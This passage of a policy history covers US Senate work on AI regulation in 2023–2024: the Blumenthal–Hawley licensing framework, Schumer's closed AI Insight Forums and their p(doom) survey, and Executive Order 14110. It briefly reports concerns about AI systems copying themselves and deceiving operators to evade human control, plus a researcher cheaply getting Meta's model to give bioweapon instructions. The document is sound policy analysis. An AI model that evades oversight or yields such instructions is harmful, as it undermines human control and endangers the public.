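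### The hearing of 12 September

The subcommittee discussed the framework on 12 September, the day before Schumer's first closed forum. Seven senators attended. In his opening statement, Blumenthal again described mass unemployment as his nightmare. Nobody used the word "extinction", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

Brad Smith, the vice chair and president of Microsoft, supported the framework and supplied some of the missing detail. Ossoff asked him whether companies would need a licence to train a model, to sell access to it or to use it. Smith replied that it should mostly be a licence to deploy, and compared it to the certificate that a new Boeing aircraft needs before an airline can fly it. He said developers might also have to tell the regulator when a training run began and ended. That would have given the regulator some warning of a dangerous model but no power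 to stop anyone from building it.

In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) also described "safety brakes" in a way that was closer to what Blumenthal had meant in July. Regulators would list the AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. Developers would have to build an off switch into these systems, operators would have to test it regularly, and the systems could run only in licensed data centres. Smith granted that few AI systems controlled such infrastructure in 2023. The brakes would help if an AI system failed while running a power grid, but they would do little about a model that had copied itself to an unlicensed computer, or one that helped a person design a virus.

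William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that uncontrollable artificial general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality". Blumenthal answered that "science fiction has a way of coming true" and asked how to prevent that. Dally replied that a model takes an input and produces an output, so it cannot cause harm unless people connect the output to something harmful. He said that in critical uses, people should keep a human in between. He was describing what careful operators would do, but he gave no reason to expect all operators to be careful. A human in between also does not help against misuse when that human wants to do harm.

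Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought Congress might settle for too little. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that companies reduce to box-checking. He wanted duties of loyalty and care, liability for defective design, and outright bans on some practices, including predictive policing and emotion recognition. Hartzog praised the senators for using many tools, but his criticism applies to their licensing proposal, because the four programmes a developer had to maintain are largely the procedural checks he distrusted. He also said lawmakers who go straight to guardrails fail to ask whether a particular system should exist at all. People who fear extinction ask the same question about the most powerful models, though Hartzog's examples were about surveillance and discrimination.

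Hawley pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot above 13, and asked about job losses at drive-through restaurants and about Microsoft's research centres in China. He did not ask how the licences would work. When he asked why parents should trust the company with their children, Smith said he was not asking for trust and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet.

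### The case against licensing

Microsoft's enthusiasm for licensing gave critics an argument against the framework. In May the company had called for licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). Microsoft's (2023) voluntary commitments that July included support for a licensing regime for highly capable models. Smith now proposed requiring developers of such models to use licensed cloud infrastructure. Microsoft sold cloud infrastructure, and such a system could easily protect the companies already in the lead. Smith acknowledged the danger of making licences so hard to get that only a few big companies could qualify.

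Blumenthal and Hawley anticipated regulatory capture, and their conflict-of-interest rules were meant to stop officials from moving back and forth between the regulator and the companies. The right to sue was probably the better safeguard, because a captured regulator could not take it away. But neither safeguard addressed who would write the technical standards, and Smith put industry standards first among the things a licensing system would need. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, a regulator that approves whatever the big companies submit is worse than one that is hard on small firms.

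Open-source developers complained instead that a university or start-up that gives its model away may have no money for audits, and that the duty to get a licence could stop it from publishing at all. Dally argued for making AI tools widely available so that a few powerful firms would not control them. He added that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, fit on a USB drive. Supporters of licensing can reply that this is the reason to check a model before its developer publishes it, since nobody can recall the copies. Smith gave the example of an academic's open-source model that does only four things well, one of which could help create the next virus. He hoped that open models would run in data centres with safety controls, but those controls would not protect against someone who runs the model elsewhere.

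Ossoff asked how any licensing system could work without international law and a level of surveillance he found inconceivable. Hartzog agreed that perfect monitoring was impossible and worried about what governments would do in trying to achieve it. Licensing could still have delayed or prevented the release of dangerous models by the few American companies then able to build the largest ones. It could not have stopped a determined group abroad, and it would have become less effective as the cost of building a given capability fell.

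The drafters' hardest problem was defining which models the law would cover. Ossoff told the witnesses that Congress would have to write a definition, and asked whether it should cover the most powerful current models or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith said that people in industry, government and universities were still working on that. Dally favored regulating by application, with strict rules for medical procedures and light ones for controlling a building's temperature. IBM had taken a similar position in May, and both approaches fit general-purpose models equally badly.

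Supporters of the framework accepted that this gap needed filling. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* called for the bill to include specific criteria, which the oversight body would adjust as it learned more. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also wrote that the government would have to define key elements before it could license developers. Altman had already suggested a threshold of computing power in May, which was a crude but workable starting point. The lack of definitions was therefore a drafting problem rather than a reason to reject licensing in principle.

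IBM rejected licensing in principle. That September its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, urged Congress to make the companies that develop and deploy AI liable for harm instead of setting up a licensing regime. An advantage of liability is that no official has to predict which models will be dangerous. But the framework already included liability, so the disagreement was over whether anything should be required before release. A lawsuit afterward may be enough for a biased loan decision, but it would come too late to prevent an epidemic.

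Dally also argued that developers who could not create models in the United States would create them elsewhere, so the government should regulate the use of models rather than their creation. He made a similar argument against strict export controls, saying that customers who could not buy American chips would buy from other countries and that software engineers would follow them. Dally thus used the rivalry framing against both the licences and the export controls in the framework. His position also served his company's interest in selling chips abroad. Smith replied that companies and countries should be willing to lose business to prevent abuse. Blumenthal compared the controls to nuclear non-proliferation, which has not always been effective but which he thought had worked in many respects.

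### A study commission or a digital regulator

Other members of Congress had already proposed new bodies to deal with AI. In June 2023 Ted Lieu, the House member who signed the extinction statement, introduced the National AI Commission Act with the Republican Ken Buck and the Democrat Anna Eshoo. It would have set up a bipartisan commission of 20 members to study AI and recommend how to regulate it. This was sensible for a Congress that knew little about AI, but the commission could only have advised, and companies would have kept releasing models while it worked.

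Two other proposals would have created permanent regulators for digital companies. Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch, both Democrats, wanted a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission. They reintroduced their bill in May 2023 with wording that covered some AI companies. In July Lindsey Graham and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren proposed a commission that would license the largest technology platforms. Their bill selected companies by size and market power, so it would probably have missed a small laboratory with a dangerous model. Blumenthal and Hawley tied the licence to the model instead, which suits catastrophic risk better. But both platform commissions were set out in bills, whose definitions other senators could amend.

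### Why no bill followed

Blumenthal told the hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, and he had also said that he wanted a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by then, according to Inside Privacy. But he and Hawley introduced no bill to create the licensing regime before that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2024 their subcommittee held another AI hearing, with witnesses who had worked at Google and OpenAI (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

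Neither senator seems to have explained publicly why no text appeared, so any account has to rely on circumstantial evidence. The most telling evidence is their lack of allies. Blumenthal had said that more hearings would help build a coalition, but none of the five other senators who came on 12 September endorsed licensing. Hirono wondered what a full measure would mean for something as widespread as AI. Kennedy said that the Senate was "not nearly ready" to write a well-designed bill and would more likely take "baby steps", which the Jim Hamilton Blog (2023), a legal blog, contrasted with a grand legislative bargain. One such step was his bill with the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz, which would have required that consumers be told when AI had generated what they were seeing and who owned the system.

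Meanwhile, the easier parts of the framework were becoming separate bills. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced one on Section 230. On the day of the hearing, Hawley joined Klobuchar, Coons and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI content in federal elections. These bills let senators act on AI without taking a position on licensing, which was harder to draft and had fewer supporters.

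Committee boundaries may also have discouraged the two sponsors. Their subcommittee dealt with legal issues in technology, including privacy and civil rights, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Blumenthal's office. A bill creating an agency to license an industry could well have gone to the Commerce Committee, which neither of them led. Schumer's group of four would not have produced the bill, since it left most of the drafting to the committees, according to National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*.

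Technical difficulty probably does not fully explain why the senators did not introduce a licensing bill in 2023. In September 2025 the same two senators introduced a bill that would keep advanced models off the market until they met its safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A 2023 bill would have forced them to choose a threshold, a standard for refusing licenses and a rule for open weights. Each choice would have given some company or colleague a reason to oppose it, whereas Microsoft could praise a one-page framework without knowing what it would require of the company.

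## The nine Senate AI Insight Forums, September to December 2023

While Blumenthal and Hawley worked through one Judiciary subcommittee, Chuck Schumer, who as majority leader largely decided what the Senate took up, wanted a process for the whole Senate. He announced it on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a national security think tank in Washington. From September to December, he and three colleagues held nine closed meetings with outside experts, which they called AI Insight Forums. The eighth was about "doomsday scenarios", and the ninth, held the same afternoon, was about national security.

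### Why Schumer went around the hearings

Schumer's speech proposed aims for Congress and a way to pursue them. The aims made up his SAFE Innovation Framework, which stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability, according to the transcript from CSIS (2023). Security covered the misuse of AI by hostile governments and domestic groups, as well as job losses. Accountability covered the tracking of children, racial bias in hiring and the unpaid use of artists' work. Foundations referred to those of democracy, chiefly elections. Explainability meant that users should be able to find out why a system gave one answer rather than another, which even experts often could not tell. Schumer placed innovation, his "North Star", above all four. He argued for safeguards partly because he thought the public would hold innovation back if it considered AI unsafe.

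Schumer said little about catastrophic risk in the speech. He listed "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the dangers and planned a forum on doomsday scenarios, but none of the four letters in his framework's acronym covered loss of control. The framework did cover competition with China. Under "foundations," he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI. The framework was also much vaguer than the page of proposals Blumenthal and Hawley published in September. Schumer mostly asked questions, including whether the government needed to do anything at all to encourage innovation.

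Schumer was more definite about procedure. He said that Congress would never arrive at the right policies through normal hearings, where each senator gets five minutes and asks about a different issue, because AI would have changed before Congress acted. Congress also lacked the long record on AI that it had on labour or health care, and experts were not sure which questions lawmakers should ask. So he wanted the experts to argue with one another in one room, "doing years of work in a matter of months". The committees would still write the bills. When the moderator asked how long legislation would take, Schumer said it would take months.

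The May hearing gave his point some support. Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific reforms and soon afterwards asked Altman how much money he made. But a hearing also leaves a public transcript, and a senator can press a witness who avoids a question. The forums had no public transcript and allowed senators little questioning.

### How the forums worked

Schumer ran the forums with his old partner Todd Young, Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republican Mike Rounds of South Dakota. The four called themselves the AI Working Group. The subjects in the table come from the group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, and the dates and guest numbers come from Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023).

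| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
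| 8 | 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

There were 165 guest places, filled by 163 people because two attended twice. By the time it took place, the eighth forum had a blunter title, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems' goals match people's goals.

The hosts moderated and the guests did most of the talking. Schumer had said that the experts would talk to one another and look for consensus "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. Reporters and the public could not attend. Guests could submit written statements of up to five pages beforehand, which Schumer's office published. The first forum lasted most of a day, but the eighth had two hours for 17 guests, an average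 of at most about seven minutes each.

### The show of hands

The first forum took place the day after the hearing on the licensing framework and drew far more attention. *CEOs tell senators* (Axios, 2023) reported that more than 60 senators came. The guests included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reported that each guest spoke for three minutes on a subject of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion.

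Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. By his account every hand went up, and he took this as a message that Congress had to try to act. But the question was broad enough that people who wanted licences for the most capable models could easily say yes, as could people who wanted labels on fake videos and IBM's Arvind Krishna, who spoke against licences in the same meeting. The show of hands committed the companies to no more than the one-sentence statement on extinction had in May.

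Attendees told Jalonick and O'Brien that Musk and Schmidt had raised existential risk. Afterwards Schumer said that only government could put in guardrails against bias, job losses "or even the kind of doomsday scenarios that were mentioned in the room". Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies algorithmic bias, said she had tried to draw attention to harms already happening. The group also discussed a new regulatory agency and staying ahead of China. In prepared remarks quoted by Axios, Zuckerberg argued that it was better for American companies to set the standard, working with their government.

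The senators disagreed about how quickly to legislate. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought Congress could pass AI legislation within a year. Rounds warned that Congress was not ready to legislate. Schumer, who had complained in June that hearings were too slow, now said that the European Union had moved too fast with its AI Act and was having to pull back.

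The guests at the second forum talked mostly about money. In *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum*, Schumer said that almost all the experts called for sustained federal investment. He cited the NSCAI and said that American leadership "can't be done on the cheap". At about the same time, the four hosts introduced a bill that, as Miller describes it, would have paid people to find flaws in AI systems and required reports on data sharing, AI in finance and military uses. Nothing in that description concerns loss of control, although Max Tegmark, president of the institute that published the pause letter, attended the forum.

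The next five forums dealt with problems that organized groups were already working on. Nurses objected to software that overrode their judgment, civil rights lawyers warned of cloned voices telling Black voters to stay home, and actors wanted a federal right to their own likeness. In late November, Young said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government.

### Seventeen estimates of doom

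Schumer opened the eighth forum on the morning of 6 December by recalling the pause letter. He asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, or could surpass the smartest humans, and spoke of an AI so powerful that people "would see it as a 'digital god'". In his prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement, Eighth AI Insight Forum* (2023), he also asked for a sober discussion of what guardrails, "if any", the country should adopt. He asked whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of AGI, but he did not name China.

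Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer then asked each of the 17 guests to give their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for AGI in thirty seconds or less. P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster, and p(hope) is its optimistic counterpart. A year earlier, it would have been hard to imagine a Senate majority leader asking a room of experts that question. One guest told Axios that it was "kind of surreal" (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*).

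No official list of the answers seems to exist, so the record is what guests later told reporters. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He gave a figure in the double digits, but said it hardly mattered whether the odds were a coin flip or Russian roulette, since both were unacceptably high. Hodan Omaar, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, gave no number. She told Miller that her estimate was about the same as for other hypothetical and unproven risks. A number of people said zero. Schumer confirmed to Axios that the subject had come up, but would not give his own figure.

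Stuart Russell refused to estimate p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He said the threat was a decision problem because the outcome, unlike the weather, depends on what people choose to do. That is a good reason not to treat p(doom) as a fixed fact. Still, a senator choosing between this problem and others needs some idea of the odds, and could have asked for an estimate that assumed Congress did nothing.

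Russell also said that the zeros "coincided almost perfectly" with the people who had a financial interest in AI, such as employees of AI companies and their investors. If he was right, the senators had a reason to discount those answers. But he was one participant describing a closed meeting, and outsiders have no tally to check his account against. The pattern could also arise because people who see no danger in AI are more likely to invest in it. Some guests raised the opposite suspicion, that companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that keep out competitors. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected this.

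Schumer told reporters that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risk than he had expected. Young said there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and wanted a way to measure them, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*.

### The written arguments

The guests could explain their reasoning more fully in their written statements. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) began by predicting that developers would probably soon build systems better than people at most mental work. He saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, since chess programs had not stopped there. Keeping such systems on humanity's side would require at least understanding how they work. Bourgon argued that nobody does, because developers train these systems on data instead of designing their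 parts. He added that an AI could do harm without being hostile, just as humans have driven many species extinct simply by pursuing goals that conflicted with those species' survival. He concluded that if anyone built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the most likely outcome would be human extinction.

Not understanding how a system works makes a disaster possible, but calling disaster the most likely outcome also requires believing that the system's goals would usually conflict with human ones and that nobody could correct them in time. For these further claims, Bourgon relied mostly on MIRI's judgment that, after more than a decade of research, humanity was nowhere near a solution. Many researchers who feared extinction would have thought it less likely than Bourgon did.

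Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who ran an investment fund, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*. A week after the forum, he described a test he had run in a letter to readers, *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023). He gave GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans were the biggest cause of them. However he worded the request, GPT-4 never called the function and chose other options, such as a publicity campaign. Ng concluded that the chance of a misaligned AI wiping out humanity by accident was "vanishingly small". The test is decent evidence that GPT-4 had learned to avoid an obvious atrocity. But Bourgon had already granted that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat, and his argument was about far more capable ones.

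Ng took misuse more seriously, and thought the possibility of a terrorist or a government using AI to build a biological weapon deserved more study. But he argued that such an attack has many steps, so if AI speeds up one that takes 10 per cent of the effort, at least 90 per cent remains. This is correct about effort, but it leaves out the case Amodei had described in July, in which people cannot finish because they lack a few pieces of scarce knowledge. A tool that supplied those pieces could make an attack possible even though it would save little labour. Experiments were needed to find out whether knowledge was the main obstacle, and Ng said he had seen no evidence that AI would have a huge impact on the whole process.

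Janet Haven, who directed Data & Society, a research institute on the social effects of technology, questioned whether Congress should legislate on such forecasts. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She wrote that the politicians who acted against nuclear war had clear evidence of what the bombs do to people, and that nothing comparable existed for AI. Meanwhile, AI was already contributing to false arrests and arbitrary decisions about medical benefits. Her description fits warnings that give no date or mechanism, but it fits Amodei's forecast badly because he gave a date and a result that testers could look for.

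Haven called catastrophe a risk worth taking into account, and argued that laws against present harms would also help with future ones. Rules for testing and reporting could reveal a model's dangerous knowledge as well as its racial bias, and a legal option to refuse an unsafe system would help in both cases. This was probably the best basis for a compromise that anyone offered at the eighth forum. But it would work only if the tests checked for biological knowledge or self-copying, which a law written with loans and hiring in mind might not require.

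Omaar compared talk of "God-like AI" with earlier fears, which proved wrong, that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI researchers had no equivalent of the well-tested theories that physicists could use to estimate the danger. Omaar accepted that policymakers could not know which experts were right about AGI, and so, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it, and alert the world if someone built it. The institute would have been cheap, and companies could have taken part voluntarily. If Bourgon was right, though, the alert would have come too late to be of much use.

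In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) argued that AI developers should have to prove to a regulator before release that their systems would not cross certain red lines, as makers of aircraft and medicines must show that their products are safe. The red lines included the self-copying and break-ins he had raised in July, as well as giving away classified information and defaming real people. He also reported that chatbots already defamed people and that nobody understood their inner workings, so his rule, taken literally, would have kept the leading chatbots of 2023 off the market. Russell expected the requirement to push companies into research on making AI predictable, but a senator might reasonably have seen it as a ban.

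Bourgon wanted a government office that could license the most advanced AI development. Regulation could start more gradually. Until the office existed, companies would test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, which could stop a project in a national security emergency. Congress would also set up a registry of advanced chips. Abroad, the United States would lead a coalition of countries that agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

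Both Russell and Bourgon used the shared-threat framing. Russell wrote that every state has a clear interest in keeping AI under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it had been on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Bourgon wanted to use export controls, the main tool of the rivalry with China, to keep advanced chips from any country that stayed outside the coalition. China also came up at this forum as a competitor. Huey-Meei Chang, a guest from Georgetown's CSET, worked there with a colleague to monitor "threats posed by Chinese artificial intelligence" (Hannas and Chang 2023, *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*). The investor Martin Casado thought the real threat was "AI doomerism", which might lead to bad regulation (Casado 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

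Schumer closed the morning with four points on which he thought everyone could agree (*Senator Schumer Closing Statement, Eighth AI Insight Forum*, 2023). He said that AI had both great promise and serious risks, that open-source development could help with safety, that the country needed enforceable guardrails against a race to the bottom, and that research on alignment was "key to decreasing existential risk" and the federal government had a role in it. The last point was remarkable for a majority leader to make, and the guests who had just answered zero probably did not agree with it. His list did not include licences, a new regulator or any agreement with other countries.

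### National security in the afternoon

On the morning of the ninth forum, Schumer told the Senate that it would cover "the risks if we fall behind the Chinese government", according to *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today's Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*. Most of the 21 guests came from technology and defence companies, the military or national security think tanks. They included Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and the heads of Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI and Scale AI, which sold software, drones or data services to the military. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, sent one person each, and one labour union attended. Miller thought this was perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums.

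Former senator Rob Portman, who had co-written the 2022 bill on global catastrophic risk, also attended this forum, but not the one on catastrophe. Schmidt, who had raised existential risk at the first forum, came too. Schumer asked him the first questions, which were about developing AI for defence and intelligence. Sources told Miller that Schmidt and most of the other industry guests answered that the government should spend more.

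Schumer's opening statement, *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks, Ninth AI Insight Forum* (2023), referred to China, its government or its investors eight times in about 450 words. He said that no discussion of AI for national security "can ignore the importance of competition with the Chinese government". A forum on national security was bound to discuss China, so his remarks about danger are more revealing than the count. That morning he had asked about pathogens and machines smarter than people, but in the afternoon the only risks he promised to address were those that adversaries could pose "if we let them get ahead on advanced AI". He did not suggest that the American military might lose control of one of its own systems.

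Some guests objected to the emphasis on speed and spending. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said that security agencies had raced to adopt AI while enforceable safeguards had "barely taken shape". Matthew Biggs, the union president, said that the "big bets" others called for were billions of taxpayers' dollars and needed strict oversight. Flournoy replied to such worries in an interview with Miller, saying that nobody wanted to adopt AI carelessly and that the question was how to expand its use quickly where that was responsible.

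Schumer nevertheless announced a consensus, as he had in the morning. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks, Ninth AI Insight Forum* (2023), he said that the country needed "robust investments" in the defence AI industry for research, development and procurement, and repeated that no effort on AI for national security could ignore China. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Axios that AI should get one per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Congress could act on such a request through the defence and appropriations bills it passed every year, but it had no comparable routine for acting on a p(doom) estimate.

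Few senators heard either discussion. Besides the four hosts, two came to at least part of the eighth forum, the Democrats Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California. Five came to at least part of the ninth: the Republican Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and the Democrats Maggie Hassan, John Hickenlooper, Amy Klobuchar and Ed Markey. The numbers are small, and a clash with a committee meeting could explain the gap. But five senators had also come to the forum on copyright a week earlier, so the eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios, had the lowest attendance of the three. Rounds and Young were the only Republican senators on Miller's list for the eighth forum, and neither Blumenthal nor Hawley was on it.

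### Closed doors and company guests

Critics objected to the closed format before the first forum. In June the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that assesses national AI policies, had written to Schumer about earlier closed briefings on AI and asked for public hearings, according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* reported Elizabeth Warren as saying that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. She attended the first forum and complained afterwards that senators just sat there and could not ask questions. Hawley, who had co-written the Senate's only licensing proposal for AI, stayed away from what was the Senate's largest meeting on the subject, calling it a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

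The other complaint was about the guest list. Miller estimated that about 60 per cent of the guests at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, put their combined wealth at 550 billion dollars and doubted that such a group could represent the public. More than 70 artists who use AI wrote to Schumer asking to be heard, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023).

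Schumer replied that the group was balanced and bipartisan. He had promised the guests' opponents a place from the start. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he said the Senate needed sceptics from labour and civil rights groups as much as developers. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, he defended holding the forums behind closed doors by saying that participants had "talked to each other unvarnished". The Senate AI Working Group later said similarly that the forums brought together people who rarely talk to one another.

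The guest lists of the later forums partly support his view. Of the 108 people at the first six, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities, according to Miller. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth, disliked the balance of the first but was glad that later ones were more diverse. Companies had a large share of the places, but they did not share one position on catastrophic risk, since Musk and some of the leading laboratories had been among those raising it.

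The secrecy did more damage, particularly to the eighth forum. Guests may be franker off camera, but the public never learned how OpenAI's and Anthropic's representatives answered when Schumer asked for their p(doom), or which guests said zero. Amodei's July warning, by contrast, was on the public record, where anyone could later hold him to it. Most senators did not attend the 6 December forum and had no transcript to read afterwards.

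### Back to the committees

Schumer had always meant the committees to write the laws. He told Axios in September that he had in mind a process like the one for the CHIPS and Science Act, with both parties involved and the committees using technical information from the forums. After the last forum, he said he expected committees to begin drafting early in 2024, but that Congress would probably not manage to legislate in every area. According to Miller, Rounds told the press that the committees now had to choose which parts of the subject to take on.

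Rounds also told reporters that the four hosts had "five or six" bills in mind, but he would not name them. He explained that committees would be less willing to take up the group's ideas if the group claimed ownership now. This was a shrewd way to handle proud committee chairs, but it also meant that nobody outside the group could tell whether any of the bills dealt with the subject of the eighth forum, and no committee had to take that subject on. Election deepfakes already had a sponsor in Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee, and military AI belonged to the Armed Services Committee, but there was no obvious committee to handle licensing for the most capable models.

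The hosts did not feel much urgency about regulation either. European negotiators were close to finishing the AI Act that week, but Rounds said he was not worried about falling behind them. He expected European rules to drive AI development to the United States, and he did not want American rules to send it to adversaries instead. The next measure due was that year's NDAA, the annual defence bill. Congress expected to release its text the same night, with some AI provisions included. "It's not going to be enough," said Rounds, who wanted AI to be part of the bill's focus every year from then on.

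## The narrowing of catastrophic risk to weapons threats, October 2023 to December 2024

On 30 October 2023, after Schumer's group had held two of its nine forums, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order listed evasion of human control among the dangers that could bring a model under government oversight. In December 2024, five senators introduced a bill that would have barred regulators from requiring tests for that danger, limiting required tests to cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

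### The executive order

Most of the order dealt with other subjects, such as jobs, civil rights and privacy. Its provisions on catastrophic risk applied to what it called dual-use foundation models. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives three examples. A model might help non-experts make or use CBRN weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The third example most naturally means loss of control.

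Companies that were developing such models, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them. Until the government issued testing guidance, they also had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons and the model's ability to copy itself, which Altman had raised in May. A company that had never tested for self-copying had nothing to report on that danger. The reporting duty also gave Commerce no power to stop a release, however bad the results were.

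The order also set a numerical threshold, which the licensing framework of September 2023 had lacked. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days.

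Congress had passed no law on advanced models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. The law firm Dorsey (2024) explained that the reporting duty rested on the need to ensure American industry could supply the country's defence. Using the Act let the administration move quickly, but it also meant that reports about AI danger were legally treated as reports about military readiness. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also ran the chip export controls, proposed a permanent rule and said it would help assess "defense-relevant capabilities" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024)). Companies would have reported every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements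 for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

Loss of control was less prominent in the government's own testing plans. The order required the Energy Department to build tools to check, at a minimum, whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats. Evasion of human control was not part of that minimum. The department ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already employed people who could judge a model's advice on building a bomb, but nobody in government had comparable experience with AI systems that deceive their operators.

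### The US AI Safety Institute

On 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that she and Biden had established a US AI Safety Institute. She said it would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use", according to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency for which Amodei had requested funding in July. Its main tasks were to evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them and work with similar institutes in allied countries, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). Elizabeth Kelly became its first director, as NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* reported.

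Congress gave the institute $10 million in its fiscal year 2024 spending law, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. That budget line was more than any hearing or framework had produced. But the institute had no statute of its own, and a later administration could change its purpose without asking Congress. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and in June 2026 lawmakers were still trying to write it into law with a draft bill (Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)).

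### The hearing behind the framework

A few senators wanted something more permanent. Their proposal drew on a hearing held on 19 September 2023 by a Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Mitt Romney of Utah, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the witnesses that he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful and spoke of enormous risks to humanity at large (transcript, U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

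Hassan said Congress had paid less attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists develop unconventional weapons. She said a researcher had told senators at the first Insight Forum, six days earlier, that his team had spent 800 dollars and a few hours getting Meta's AI system to give instructions for a biological weapon. But she also worried about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, for instance while running critical infrastructure, and wanted research into AI that could not easily behave that way.

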